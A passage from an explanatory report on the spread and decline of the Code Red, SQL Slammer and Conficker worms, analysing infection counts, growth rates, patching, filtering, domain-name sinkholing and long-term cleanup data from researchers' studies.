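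Her range was right, although the worm took longer to reach it. By the end of 1 August CAIDA had counted about 275,000 infected addresses. The busiest hour began at 14:00 UTC and added 29,710. Staniford found a K of only 0.7, which means a doubling time of 59 minutes. That evening he wrote that the worm had already "pretty much saturated", in a message that Ken Williams (2001) quotes in *CRv2 August 1st dynamics*.

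### Who patched

Every day from 24 July to 28 August, CAIDA picked 10,000 of the 359,000 addresses at random and tested whether a vulnerable server was still running there. In the last week of July, the number of patched machines rose by an average of only 1.5 percent a day, despite heavy news coverage and public warnings that the worm would return. When it did return, only 32 percent of the servers whose status CAIDA could determine had been patched, even though all the machines in the sample had supposedly been infected once already. The patched share then rose to 64 percent.

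The table gives the ten countries with the most infected addresses on 19 July and the share that owners had patched by 14 August.

| Country | Share of infected addresses | Patched by 14 August |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 44% | 60% |
| South Korea | 11% | 20% |
| China | 5% | 13% |
| Taiwan | 4% | 15% |
| Canada | 3% | 58% |
| United Kingdom | 3% | 66% |
| Germany | 3% | 56% |
| Australia | 2% | 37% |
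| Japan | 2% | 39% |
| Netherlands | 2% | 46% |

Moore and colleagues see a gap between English-speaking and other countries, and call for better warnings in other languages. Language may have played a part, but it can't fully explain the gap, because Australia did worse than Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. The kind of owner mattered too. By 14 August, 81 percent of addresses with names ending in .edu were patched, compared with 51 percent for .net, which many internet providers used. At home.com, a cable internet provider with more infected addresses than any other named domain, CAIDA found 44 percent of the sampled addresses unpatched and only 5 percent patched. Most of the rest either did not answer or refused the connection.

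Those missing answers make the survey hard to interpret. An address might not have responded because the owner had switched off the web server, the provider was blocking web traffic, or the machine had moved to another address. The first two would have protected the machine almost as well as a patch, so fewer machines may still have been exposed than the survey suggests.

### Two million addresses, far fewer machines

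Between 2 and 16 August, CAIDA saw two million addresses sending out the worm, but only 143,000 were active in the busiest ten minutes of that period. The numbers differ mainly because many internet providers lend addresses to their customers for a limited time, a system called DHCP. A dial-up customer who got a new address every day could appear as 15 infected machines over those 15 days.

To test this, the researchers counted how many addresses in each small block of neighbouring addresses were ever infected, and compared that total with the largest number active in any two hours. In some blocks the two numbers were equal, as they would be if machines kept their addresses. In many more, the total was up to 15 times the number active at once. Moore and colleagues conclude that counting addresses does not reliably measure the number of infected machines over periods longer than 24 hours.

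The count of active addresses is also inaccurate, because it misses machines that are switched off. The number of infected addresses rose sharply at about 08:00 local time and fell in the afternoon and evening. The researchers suspect that many were office computers whose users did not know they were running a web server. Windows 2000 Professional, the desktop edition, did not install IIS by default, so these machines either ran the server edition or had had IIS added. Shutting them down each evening would have removed the worm, but the unpatched machines could be infected again when they were switched on the next morning. At a K of 0.7, the worm would have taken less than an hour and a half on average to reinfect one of them.

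The growth rate can also be used to estimate how many vulnerable machines were left. Because the worm's program had not changed, the drop in K from 1.8 to 0.7 suggests that about 39 percent of the original vulnerable machines remained, or about 140,000 of 360,000. That is close to the 143,000 active at once, although CAIDA's count also includes machines infected with CodeRedII, a different worm that appeared on 4 August. Applying the peak formula to the 29,710 new infections in the busiest hour gives about 170,000. The count of 275,000 addresses on 1 August is therefore probably too high, because it includes machines that changed address during the day and machines that were on at different hours. The July count of 359,000 may be too high for the same reasons, though it covered a shorter period.

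### CodeRedII

CodeRedII used the same flaw as Code Red, but its code was unrelated. It was named after a piece of text in that code. After infecting a machine, it installed a backdoor that gave full control to anyone who knew of it. It then waited a day, restarted the machine and began to spread. The delay made it harder for an owner to find the source of the infection, because the connection that had infected the machine was by then a day old in the logs. Unlike Code Red, CodeRedII survived a reboot, so owners had to both patch the machine and remove the worm.

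CodeRedII also chose its targets differently. One probe in eight went to a random address. Half went to addresses that shared the first of the four numbers in the infected machine's own address, and three in eight to addresses that shared the first two. Machines with nearby addresses are more likely to run the same software, and local probing also helped the worm spread behind firewalls. However, it could infect only machines running Windows 2000. It crashed those running the older Windows NT.

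CAIDA didn't detect CodeRedII's arrival because of the local probing. The large block of addresses it monitored contained no vulnerable machines, so it received only the random probes, and the researchers saw no increase in traffic when the new worm appeared. They couldn't tell the two worms apart without recording the contents of the probes. Arbor Networks, a network security company, separated them and found three CodeRedII probes for every one from Code Red, but this ratio would have varied a lot from place to place. At Lawrence Berkeley, Staniford and colleagues identified 139,000 machines attacking with Code Red and 125,000 with CodeRedII over several months.

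CodeRedII stopped on 1 October 2001, as programmed, but this did not close the backdoors it had installed. Nimda, a worm released on 18 September, spread in at least five ways, one of which was to search for those backdoors.

### The monthly returns

Code Red outlasted CodeRedII. Staniford and colleagues saw it return every month after October 2001, stronger each time. They did not know why, but suggested that people were still connecting new, unpatched Windows 2000 servers with IIS installed. If so, these servers provided the inflow of susceptible machines that can keep an infection going.

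Patching had not brought the worm close to dying out. With a K of 0.7 and one reboot a day, the reproduction number R would still have been about 17 if machines restarted at random times, or about 8 if each restarted at a fixed hour. The few machines with wrong clocks could therefore start a new outbreak each month. The worm was still returning when Staniford and colleagues wrote their paper in 2002, but the Berkeley record covers less than a year and cannot show how long it kept returning.

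## SQL Slammer, 2003

SQL Slammer, also called Sapphire, spread through Microsoft's database program SQL Server 2000 and through MSDE, a smaller version of the same engine included in other products. It started shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, 25 January 2003. Like the Morris worm and Code Red, it exploited a program that did not check the length of incoming data. David Litchfield of Next Generation Security Software had found the flaw, and Microsoft had released a patch in July 2002, six months before the outbreak.

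### One packet and no waiting

The worm was 376 bytes long. With its addressing information, it fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes, about a tenth of the size of Code Red. It travelled by UDP, a protocol that lets a machine send a packet without first setting up a connection. The packet went to port 1434, a number that identifies which program on the receiving machine should handle it. If a vulnerable database was listening on that port, that one packet infected it.

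Code Red used TCP, which requires the target to answer before any data can follow. Each of its threads sent a request and then waited for a reply or a time-out, and most addresses never replied. Such a worm is latency-limited, meaning its speed depends on how long it waits for answers. More threads would help, but an operating system can run only so many at once. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* puts Code Red's scanning rate at about six addresses a second, close to the 5.3 that its measured growth implies.

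Only the bandwidth of its connection limited how fast a copy of Slammer could send packets, because it picked an address, sent the packet and moved on without waiting for a reply. A copy could send about 280 packets a second for every megabit per second of upload capacity. The fastest copy the researchers observed directly sent 26,000 a second, and the average early in the outbreak was about 4,000, nearly 700 times Code Red's rate. A TCP worm could come close to this speed by sending requests continuously and handling the replies in a separate thread, though it would be harder to write.

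### Six to ten seconds

The formula for random probing gives an estimate of Slammer's growth. With 4,000 probes a second and 75,000 vulnerable machines,

K = 4,000 × 75,000 / 2^32 ≈ 0.070 per second,

or 4.2 per minute. The doubling time, ln 2 / K, is 9.9 seconds.

*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, gives a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, plus or minus one, as equivalent to a growth rate K of 7 per minute. But a K of 7 implies a doubling time of only 5.9 seconds. The 8.5 seconds match 1/K, so this seems to be the same mistake as in Code Red's 37 minutes. The paper's fit to data from DShield, a project that collects firewall logs from many networks, has a K of 6.7, which implies a doubling time of 6.2 seconds.

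A K of 7 would require either about 125,000 vulnerable machines or an average of 6,700 probes a second. There could well have been 125,000 vulnerable machines, because 75,000 is a minimum. Two days after the outbreak, *Internet Recovering From Slammer Attack* (Gaudin, 2003) reported that the antivirus company F-Secure estimated up to 200,000 computers were infected. The doubling time was therefore probably between 6 and 10 seconds, or 150 to 250 times shorter than Code Red's.

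Fast probing also makes rarer software worth attacking. Moore and colleagues point out that worms had seemed to pose little threat when fewer than about 20,000 machines were vulnerable, because so few probes would find one. If each infected machine sent 4,000 probes a second, the number of infections among 20,000 vulnerable machines would double every 37 seconds and reach 90 percent of them in about 11 minutes.

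### How it slowed itself

For about 40 seconds, the probes in the DShield data grew as the simple equation predicts, and Weaver and colleagues saw no sign that the worm had started from a prepared list of targets. Then the growth suddenly slowed. After about three minutes the worm reached its full rate of more than 55 million probes a second across the internet. That is about 730 probes a second from each of 75,000 machines, less than a fifth of the early average.

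The missing probes never left the infected machines' own networks. Once one or two copies had filled a site's outgoing connection, further infections there added almost nothing to the total number of probes getting out, because another copy could send packets only by crowding out the others. Some networks also failed under the load.

Congestion from the worm's own traffic protected few machines. At 55 million probes a second, each address receives one every 78 seconds on average, and nine addresses in ten receive at least one within three minutes. Moore and colleagues estimate that Slammer infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The simple equation, which ignores congestion, predicts 90 percent a little over three minutes after the first infection, so congestion delayed the worm by several minutes at most.

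The 90 percent figure is an estimate based on how much of the address space the probes covered. The researchers could not observe when each machine was infected, partly because of mistakes in the worm's random number generator. The worm's programmer had borrowed a standard formula but got one constant wrong and failed to clear a value left over in memory. As a result, two bits of the target address never changed while a copy was running, which limited each copy to at most a quarter of all addresses. Many copies cycled repeatedly through far fewer.

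The mistakes in Slammer's random number generator hardly affected the outbreak as a whole. Each copy took its seed from the number of milliseconds since its machine had started, so the copies did not all share the same lists of addresses, unlike those of Code Red's first version. Together they probed all addresses about equally often. But the mistakes greatly affected the count of infections. The monitors covered one address in 16,384, and many copies had none of those addresses on their lists, so the 74,856 infected addresses recorded in the first 30 minutes are a lower bound. The same fault would have made it hard for defenders to compile a list of infected machines to block.

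### Harm without a payload

Slammer did not delete or steal anything, but its traffic disrupted airline flights, an election, part of Bank of America's cash machine network and the data-entry terminals of the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Kaspersky's *The decline and fall of Slammer?* (2011) reports that the worm cut off the internet in South Korea for a few hours.

Most of the damage came from infected machines inside the affected organisation. In *Slammer* (2023), a post for APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, John Kristoff recalls that a handful of infected machines made the external connection almost unusable at DePaul University, where he was a network operator. The worm also sent packets to a huge number of addresses, including some reserved for sending to many receivers at once. This exhausted the memory or processors of some routers and switches, and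 several switches at Berkeley needed resetting even after staff had removed the infected machines. Most of the large backbone networks kept working.

Slammer could also disrupt networks it had not infected. Adiscon's *SQL Slammer Lessons* argues that overloaded equipment discards UDP packets first, because TCP guarantees delivery and UDP does not. The domain name system, which turns names into numeric addresses, relies mostly on UDP. According to Adiscon, the system's central servers were unreachable at times during the attack.

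At the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio, the worm got round a firewall that already blocked port 1434. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2003) found that it infected a consultant's server, crossed a private line that joined the company's network behind the firewall, and from there reached the plant network. The display that shows operators the reactor's main safety readings failed at 16:50, more than 16 hours after the outbreak began, and stayed off for 4 hours and 50 minutes. The plant's process computer was down for over six hours. Control and protection systems kept working. Staff cleared the worm by shutting down the infected server, which they patched before reconnecting. The plant's computer engineers had not known that a patch existed.

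### An easy port to block

Within an hour of the outbreak, many sites were blocking UDP packets to port 1434. Weaver and colleagues say a substantial response began two or three hours after release, so the first filters probably covered only a small part of the internet. The filters relieved congested networks but barely limited the number of infections. The researchers estimate that an effective defence had to act within 30 seconds to a minute.

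Slammer was easy to filter because its packets were easy to recognise, existing routers could block them, and little else of importance used the port. If the worm had attacked web servers on port 80 or name servers on UDP port 53, blocking the port would have cut off every healthy server that used it. *Inside the Slammer Worm* suggests that such a filter could have done more harm than the worm.

Even port 1434 has some legitimate traffic. A computer that looks up a name picks a temporary port for the reply, and occasionally it picks 1434. Kristoff showed in 2023 that a name server at Northwestern University answered his query from port 1433 but not the same query from port 1434, so the filter was still in place after twenty years. If computers chose evenly among all ports above 1023, such a filter would block only about one lookup in 64,000.

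Some backbone operators were reluctant to filter traffic because they saw their job as delivering packets, but many put in temporary filters anyway. After the outbreak, Kristoff persuaded DePaul to limit the rate of UDP traffic instead. On each 100-megabit connection to a group of users' machines, the router let out at most 10 megabits of UDP per second. Ordinary programs rarely needed more, while an infected machine would hit the limit, which would expose the infection. The limit would have cut the output of a fast-sending copy of the worm by about 90 percent without anyone having to recognise the worm first.

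On an infected machine behind a filter, the worm kept sending copies of itself until somebody restarted or disconnected the machine, which made the machine easy to find. Moore and colleagues warn that a worm that stopped sending after ten minutes could have stayed on more than 75,000 machines, many of which might never have been identified.

### Databases nobody knew they had

Many owners did not realise they were running a Microsoft database. Microsoft's *Application Center 2000 and the Slammer Worm* states that this server-management product installed the database, MSDE, by default. Stefan Laudat, an administrator, wrote on a security mailing list that two security products at his company might have done the same (Laudat, 2003). A list of such products on the security site GRC includes a help-desk program, the computer game *Age of Mythology* and a patch-management system.

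*SQL slammer analysed* (Willison, 2003) reports analyst Robert Graham's finding that MSDE accounted for most of the infections. Owners were less likely to patch MSDE or put it behind a firewall than they were with SQL Server itself. Even those who knew about the flaw had trouble, because Microsoft's first patch caused problems on some working systems. *Remembering SQL Slammer* (Kristoff) says that Microsoft issued later versions of the patch and then withdrew them.

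Slammer could survive on very few machines. Suppose each infected machine sends 4,000 probes a second and restarts once a day at random. The reproduction number R then stays above 1 as long as about 12 vulnerable machines can reach one another. If each machine can upload only one megabit per second, fewer than 180 are still enough. Restarts therefore could not end the outbreak until nearly all of the vulnerable machines had been patched, retired or put behind filters.

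Records from the following years fit this. *SQL Slammer doing the rounds again?* (Tancsa, November 2003) noted that the number of sources had risen slightly over 70 days. In October 2010 Kevin Liston of the SANS Internet Storm Center, a volunteer group that monitors attacks, asked people to track down infected machines and contact their owners. According to his *SQL Slammer Clean-up* (Liston, 2010), his monitor of unused addresses recorded 54 infected sources on the first day of the month and 79 at the end. Of the 47 machines that had appeared on more than ten days, about 13 seemed to have stopped sending traffic.

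The lack of further traffic from those machines to Liston's addresses was weak evidence that anyone had cleaned them. A machine that restarted and was reinfected got a new seed, and its new list of targets might not include his addresses. It would then disappear from his records while still attacking other machines.

### The drop of March 2011

On 21 March 2011 Shortt (2011), in *Port 1434*, published DShield's daily figures and asked readers what had happened. The table gives a selection.

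| March 2011 | Log entries | Addresses probed | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60,921 | 46,609 | 140 |
| 9 | 38,503 | 32,512 | 151 |
| 10 | 23,459 | 19,438 | 106 |
| 11 | 1,411 | 1,282 | 49 |
| 12 | 1,740 | 1,702 | 30 |
| 20 | 766 | 635 | 34 |

Kaspersky's separate data confirmed the drop. The number of machines attacked each day fell from over 200,000 to about 15,000, and the number of sources fell from 711 on 8 March to 296 on 12 March. In both sets of data, traffic fell much further than the number of sources. Between 8 and 11 March, DShield's log entries fell by 98 percent and its sources by 65 percent.

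A few machines on fast connections could account for the difference. One reader sent Shortt figures showing that a single address had produced two thirds of the traffic on his own network from 8 to 10 March. His network would have received only some of the copies, so the share may have been different elsewhere. Still, switching off or blocking a few such machines would have removed most of the traffic and left most of the infections in place.

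Kaspersky considered three possible causes for the drop in attacks and confirmed none. The earthquake in Japan struck on 11 March 2011, after the decline had begun, and few of the attacked machines were Japanese. Microsoft published its monthly patches at about the time of the drop, but none concerned SQL Server, and owners who had ignored a patch since 2002 were unlikely to install new ones. The third possible cause was that a large internet provider had begun to filter port 1434. Kaspersky rejected this because attacks fell in China, Russia, Brazil, the United States and Spain, and no known provider operates in all of them.

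That objection is weaker than it looks, because the country figures appear to count the machines under attack. The worm chose its targets at random, so a filter near a few very active sources would have reduced attacks everywhere. The fall in the number of source countries, from almost 50 to 18, is harder to attribute to one provider. Shortt's readers also suggested that China's national firewall was responsible, or that somebody had patched the infected machines without their owners' permission, but nobody produced evidence for either. A filter or shutdown affecting the busiest machines fits the figures best, but the cause remains unknown.

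### The reported return

The security company Check Point reported a "massive increase" in attack attempts between 28 November and 4 December 2016 in *SQL Slammer Comeback*. The targets were in 172 countries, and the most active sources had addresses in China, Vietnam, Mexico and Ukraine. The announcement gives no cause, and its text includes no absolute numbers. Check Point's *April's Most Wanted Malware* (2017) ranked Slammer third among malware families worldwide and reported that it affected 4 percent of organisations.

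DShield's data show no matching rise in infected machines. On 30 November 2016, during Check Point's surge, Ullrich reported in *Take Back Wednesday?* (2016) that about 50 sources a day were probing port 1434, roughly the level that remained after the drop of March 2011. In 2003 and 2004 there had been 20,000 to 30,000 a day. After removing known research scanners from the 2016 count, he had 28 sources left, and he could not tell whether those were infected or were also research projects.

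A very small number of machines could have produced the infection attempts Check Point saw, so more attempts, or more organisations receiving them, need not mean more infections. One copy of the worm with a 100-megabit connection sends about 28,000 packets a second and can try a quarter of all internet addresses in under 11 hours, reaching organisations in almost every country. Check Point's Maya Horowitz told SC Media that the company had seen only the attempts to reach more servers, so it could not tell whether anyone had changed the worm.

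By early 2023 even this remnant seemed to be gone. Kristoff recorded traffic at about 300 widely scattered systems for several weeks and received no Slammer packets. One infected machine with one megabit per second of upload capacity would have reached one of those systems about every 14 hours on average, so an active copy on the open internet would very probably have shown up. Copies inside private networks or behind the old filters on port 1434 would not have shown up.

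## Conficker, 2008 to the present

Conficker began to spread in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows machines. Its author designed each copy to check regularly for new files or instructions, so the infected machines formed a botnet, a network of machines that someone can control remotely. Within months defenders had largely cut the controllers off from the machines, but the infections lasted for years.

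### Three ways into a machine

Conficker A, the first version, used a flaw in the Windows service that shares files and printers over a network. A specially crafted request could make Windows 2000, XP, Server 2003 or Vista run the sender's code without a password. Microsoft released a patch on 23 October 2008, outside its monthly schedule, because attack code was already circulating. *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* (Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran) mentions reports that hackers in China had been selling such code for $37.80.

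*Conficker Working Group* (2011), the Rendon Group's report for the US Department of Homeland Security, quotes figures for the first night from addresses monitored at SRI, where Porras and his co-authors worked. For most of 20 November, about 3,000 machines an hour probed these addresses, nearly all of them infected with older malware. The number began to rise at 18:00 and reached 115,000 by 09:00 the next day. Conficker must have doubled at least five times in those 15 hours, or at least once every three hours on average. It spread this fast even though a mistake in its random number generator left more than three quarters of all internet addresses unprobed.

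The security company Qualys estimated that 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009, which left them vulnerable to Conficker. Some organisations had chosen not to use automatic patching because they feared it would disrupt working systems, and Porras and colleagues suggest that a hospital in Sheffield was one of them.

Conficker B appeared on 29 December 2008 and added two ways to spread. It tried more than 240 common passwords on other machines' shared folders and copied itself wherever one worked. It also copied itself to USB sticks and other removable drives, with a file that made Windows offer to run it when somebody plugged the drive in. The menu entry read "Open folder to view files", which led many users to start the worm themselves.

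Both new routes worked on patched machines because neither used the flaw. The October patch changed how Windows handled one kind of network request, but did not stop a copy that arrived with a correctly guessed password or one that a user started from a menu. One infected laptop or USB stick could therefore spread the worm through an office where every machine had the patch. Patching gave immunity to only one route, so a cleaned and patched machine could catch the worm again, as in the SIS model. The Rendon Group reports that people who saved their files to a USB stick before cleaning a machine reinfected it when they plugged the stick back in.

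Nobody knows how many infections came by each route. Porras and colleagues believe the two new routes contributed a lot, and their monitoring data somewhat support this. Probing had been fairly steady under variant A. After variant B appeared, it rose and followed a strong daily rhythm, which they attribute to people plugging in drives. CAIDA also saw probing increase from 29 December.

### Cutting off repairs

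Conficker started whenever Windows started, so it survived a reboot, which would have removed Code Red or Slammer. The worm switched off Windows' automatic updates and built-in security programs, and it reset the restore point that would have let an owner return the machine to its state before the infection. Variant B shut down certain antivirus products and blocked access to security companies' websites. Variant C also disabled Windows' safe mode, which people use for repairs. Once a second, it looked for running programs with the names of antivirus, patching or diagnostic tools and closed them.

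Conficker partly repaired the flaw it had used. According to Porras and colleagues, it changed the vulnerable code so that an attack would work only if it matched Conficker's own. This kept rival malware out and let copies of the worm send each other new files.

On 11 January 2009 Microsoft updated its malware removal tool to recognise early versions of Conficker. Windows delivered that tool through automatic updates, which the worm had switched off, so an infected machine was unlikely to be repaired unless its owner noticed something wrong. Conficker used little processing power or bandwidth, so an infection could go unnoticed for years, whereas the Morris worm had been discovered within hours because it overloaded machines.

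### The contest over domain names

Defenders can block a botnet's control server if its address is fixed. Conficker avoided a fixed address by generating domain names from the date. Every copy of variant A produced the same list of 250 random-looking names each day and tried them in turn. The controllers could produce the same list, so they could reach every online copy by registering just one of the names. Each copy took the date from one of six large websites, including Google and Yahoo, rather than relying only on the machine's own clock as Code Red had.

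The defenders could produce the lists too, once they had worked out the method. They could then register the names first and point them at a sinkhole, a server that records which machines call but gives them no orders. They could not use it to remove the worm, because Conficker ran only files that carried its author's digital signature. (Registering a single name halted most of WannaCry's spread in 2017, because that worm stopped when the name answered.)

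Defenders had tried advance registration in November 2008 against Srizbi, a spam botnet. The security company FireEye registered the botnet's names for about two weeks, then ran out of money, and the controllers took the botnet back. Against Conficker, a small company called Support Intelligence was registering 500 names a day at its own expense. On 28 January 2009 it asked for help from ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes what followed from ICANN's side. On 3 February ICANN managers met police, researchers and the affected registries, which manage endings such as .com. The registries began to block the names, and ICANN waived its fees.

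The alliance became known as the Conficker Working Group. Microsoft announced it on 12 February and offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest of the worm's author. By then, the group had registered every Conficker domain name for the next ten days. The author soon responded with new variants. The dates and counts below come from the three reports, which do not always agree.

| Variant | First seen | Names generated per day | Endings used | Main change |
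|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 November 2008 | 250 | 5 | |
| B | 29 December 2008 | 250 | 8 | Spread by weak passwords and USB drives |
| C | Late February or early March 2009 | 50,000, from 1 April | 110 or 116 | Copies could update each other |
| E | 7 April 2009 | None listed | None listed | Installed spam and fake antivirus programs |

Sources also name the variants differently. SRI and the Working Group used B++ for a mid-February version that could receive files without looking up a domain. Microsoft called that version C, and used D for the variant the Working Group called C.

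Variant C forced defenders to deal with more than 100 country registries as well as the few that ran .com and similar endings. Some of the worm's randomly generated names also belonged to real businesses. One was a Southwest Airlines address that millions of infected machines were due to contact on 13 March, and the airline redirected it to a sinkhole. Piscitello concludes that blocking names does not scale, since a worm's author can lengthen the list with almost no effort while every registry has to do more work.

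On 10 and 17 March, the Working Group also failed to register domain names it should have blocked, and the controllers used them to upgrade machines from earlier variants to C. The Rendon Group counts two missed names in one passage and three in another. Some machines had already upgraded on 5 March, which may explain the difference. Nearly a million machines moved to variant C.

On 1 April, when variant C began using its long list of domain names, little happened, despite weeks of alarming news coverage. The Rendon Group writes that the Working Group blocked every name. Piscitello is more cautious, noting that some country registries would not act without a court order and that the Working Group had doubted that all of them would take part in time.

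Blocking every name mattered, even though each copy tried only 500 of the 50,000 each day. If copies chose at random, the controllers could have reached 1 percent of them in a day by registering one name, and half by registering about 70. Blocking 99 percent of the names would have left 500 free each day, more than enough for the controllers to reach most copies.

The controllers did not need the domain names, because variant C also had a peer-to-peer channel. A copy could search for other infected machines and exchange signed files with them directly, and blocking domain names did not stop this. In the second week of April the controllers sent out variant E through this channel. (Piscitello's table dates it to 1 April, but the other accounts put it between 7 and 9 April.) Variant E installed a program called Waledac, which sent spam, and a fake antivirus program, which showed false virus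 warnings and sold a useless remedy. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, report that close to a million people paid $50 to $100 for the fake antivirus program. In 2011 police in several countries arrested members of the group behind it.

Variant E deleted itself on 3 May 2009, as programmed, but the machines remained infected with variant C. The Rendon Group knew of no further update or order from Conficker's author.

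### Control lost, infections kept

The Working Group's members thought their greatest success was keeping the controllers away from variants A and B. The Rendon Group based its report on interviews with 15 of those members, who also reviewed the draft, so the report is partly a self-assessment. But the blocking clearly worked for A and B, apart from the lapses in March. It cannot explain why the controllers stopped using variant C, because they could still use the peer-to-peer channel. The report suggests that the publicity may have frightened them off. In *Conficker* (Prince 2010), Mikko Hypponen of the antivirus company F-Secure called the result a "headless botnet".

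Working Group members said that removing the worm from infected machines was an "absolute failure" and had been "barely even touched". Variants A and B could keep infecting other machines without commands. A year after the outbreak began, the Rendon Group estimated that 5 to 13 million machines, behind about 6 million internet addresses, had A or B, and it saw no sign that cleanup was reducing the number.

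Variant C suggests how quickly Conficker declined without new infections. The Rendon Group's table of variants lists no way for C to infect new machines, only ways for it to receive updates. (Piscitello lists such routes, but he merges C with B++.) The number of addresses with variant C fell from over a million in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in early December, halving about every five months. If A and B had lost machines at the same rate, they would have lost about 26,000 of their six million addresses a day. Symantec estimated in May 2009 that Conficker was infecting 50,000 machines a day, including some that had been infected before. Owners were probably cleaning or replacing infected machines all along, while new infections offset the losses.

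The blocking had no natural end either, because as long as machines remained infected, anyone with the author's signing key could take them over again by registering an unblocked name. Most country registries agreed to continue blocking until the end of 2009, and some then stopped blocking variant C's names. CNews' *Побежденный семь лет назад червь Retadup снова заражает устройства в России* (2026) reports a later example of this danger, in which attackers revived Retadup, a worm neutralised in 2019, by re-registering its old control domains in 2024.

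### Six years of sinkhole records

Asghari and colleagues used the sinkholes' unusually long record, from February 2009 to September 2014, to measure how quickly people cleaned their machines. They argued that changes in the number of infections would mostly reflect cleanup, because the controllers were gone and the patch had long been available.

They first had to deal with changing addresses, which had also distorted the Code Red counts. A Dutch internet customer often kept an address for months, while a German one usually got a new address every day. The researchers counted the different addresses seen in each hour and averaged these counts. This misses machines that were off or did not contact the sinkhole in that hour, but it allows fair comparisons of how fast the numbers changed. They also divided the counts by each country's number of broadband subscribers and removed sudden drops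 caused by sinkhole failures.

The study covers 62 countries. It leaves out India, where many customers share an IP address, although India was among the countries with the most infections. It also leaves out Malaysia, where the data suggest somebody was filtering traffic for the whole country.

For each country, the researchers fitted a curve in two parts. Up to the peak, infections follow the logistic equation that Staniford and colleagues had used for Code Red. After the peak, at time t_p, the number of infected machines, n(t), falls by a constant percentage each week:

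n(t) = H · e^(−γ(t − t_p)),

where H is the height of the peak and γ is the decay rate. The researchers also tried the SIR model, which fitted reasonably well, but they rejected it because it assumes constant rates over six years and no reinfection. For some countries, quite different values also fitted the data equally well, which would have made comparisons meaningless. Their own curve describes the numbers without explaining them, and it fitted every country closely.

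Infections peaked in most countries around the end of 2010, two years after the patch. Asghari and colleagues think the worm had by then run out of unprotected machines, and that companies may have brought reinfection under control. They found no outside event that triggered the decline, which began before the arrests of 2011.

The median decay rate was 0.009 per week, or 37 percent a year, so the number of infected machines halved about every 18 months. The number fell by 23 percent a year in the slowest countries and by more than half in the fastest. Nearly a million machines remained infected after six years. At the median rate, that implies a peak of five to six million, close to the address counts from late 2009.

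### Why some countries did better

Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had set up national anti-botnet centres. These typically collected data on infected machines, passed it to internet providers so the providers could warn customers, and offered help with removal. The researchers found no measurable effect on the growth, peak or decline of infections, although they had expected these countries to clean up faster. A test of the difference in decay rates gave a p-value of 0.54, meaning a difference at least this large would occur by chance more than half the time.

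The study found evidence against two possible explanations for the centres' apparent lack of effect. The centres worked mainly through internet providers that serve households, but most infected machines in most of these countries were on such networks, so this focus does not explain the result. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands said they had passed the sinkhole data on, so the centres there had apparently not ignored Conficker. The providers may have done little with the data because the botnet had lost its controllers and seemed harmless.

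The centres may still have helped, because with so few countries in one group, only a large effect would have shown up. Germany's centre opened in 2010, and its staff said much of the country's response to Conficker came earlier. Finland, which had a system for notifying owners of infected computers from 2005, kept its infection rates low. Two North American internet providers that warned customers on their own initiative also had relatively low infection peaks, though they said some customers ignored repeated warnings and others caught the worm again soon after cleaning their computers.

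Other factors explained much more. Countries' peak hourly counts ranged from 0.01 percent to over 1 percent of broadband subscribers. Countries where more people used Windows XP or Vista had higher peaks, with a correlation of 0.55. The researchers then divided each peak by the share of XP and Vista users. A country's software piracy rate and its score on an index of information and communication technology (ICT) infrastructure, use and skills together accounted for 78 percent of the remaining variation.

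Piracy had a stronger association with infection rates than ICT development did. With ICT development held equal, a country one standard deviation above the average for piracy had 5.5 times as many infections per XP or Vista user as a country one standard deviation below it. The ratio for countries with low ICT development compared with high was 2.2. Users of pirated Windows often turn off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable their copy, although Microsoft says it supplies security updates to them too. That would explain the link, but the study compares whole countries, so it cannot show that the users with pirated copies were the ones with infections.

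These factors explain how high infections peaked, but they explain little about how fast infections declined. To check whether some of the decline came from people upgrading Windows or replacing old computers, the researchers compared it with the fall in the combined market share of XP and Vista between January 2011 and June 2013. They found only a weak correlation of 0.26. In many countries, Conficker infections fell more slowly than the use of the vulnerable systems.

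Asghari and colleagues conclude that people with infected machines were less likely than average to upgrade. The sinkhole data show only the net change in infections, so new infections may also have slowed the decline. Either way, deliberate cleaning had at most a modest effect in those countries, since replacing infected machines at the average rate would alone have reduced the numbers faster than they actually fell.

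An abandoned Conficker infection could still matter to the computer's owner, because a machine open to Conficker was probably open to other malware. The researchers compared six weeks of Conficker sinkhole records from late 2014 with those for GameOver Zeus, a botnet that criminals used for bank fraud. About 284,000 IP addresses appeared in both, 15 percent of the 1.9 million recorded for GameOver Zeus. Computers can share or change addresses, which can distort this comparison. When the researchers matched addresses day by day, the overlap fell to 6 percent. They still considered that high, because Conficker and GameOver Zeus had each infected only a small share of broadband customers.

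### How many are left

DomainTools' *Farsight TXT Record* reports that in about 2015, nearly seven years after Conficker appeared, sinkholes still routinely recorded over 700,000 infected addresses. Graham Cluley's *Seven years on, the Conficker worm is not dead… but dominating* cites a Working Group estimate of over 600,000 from about the same time. The table compares these figures with earlier ones.

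| Date | Count | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Early February 2009 | About 1 million with A, under 3 million with B | Active addresses (Porras and colleagues) |
| October 2009 | About 7 million | Infected systems, an estimate by the Shadowserver Foundation (Piscitello) |
| Late 2009 | 5 to 13 million | Machines with A or B (The Rendon Group) |
| About 2014 | Nearly 1 million | Infected machines (Asghari and colleagues) |
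| About 2015 | Over 700,000 | Addresses seen at sinkholes (DomainTools) |
| About 2015 | Over 600,000 | Addresses, a Working Group estimate (Graham Cluley) |

Later figures instead count how often the antivirus company Trend Micro detected the worm on customers' machines. Kaldata's *Conficker* gives 290,000 detections in 2015, 300,000 in 2016 and 330,000 in part of 2017. These figures show that the worm was still reaching new machines, but not that infections were rising, because one infected machine can cause many detections on others. The most affected organisations were in government, manufacturing and healthcare, where old systems often stay in use.

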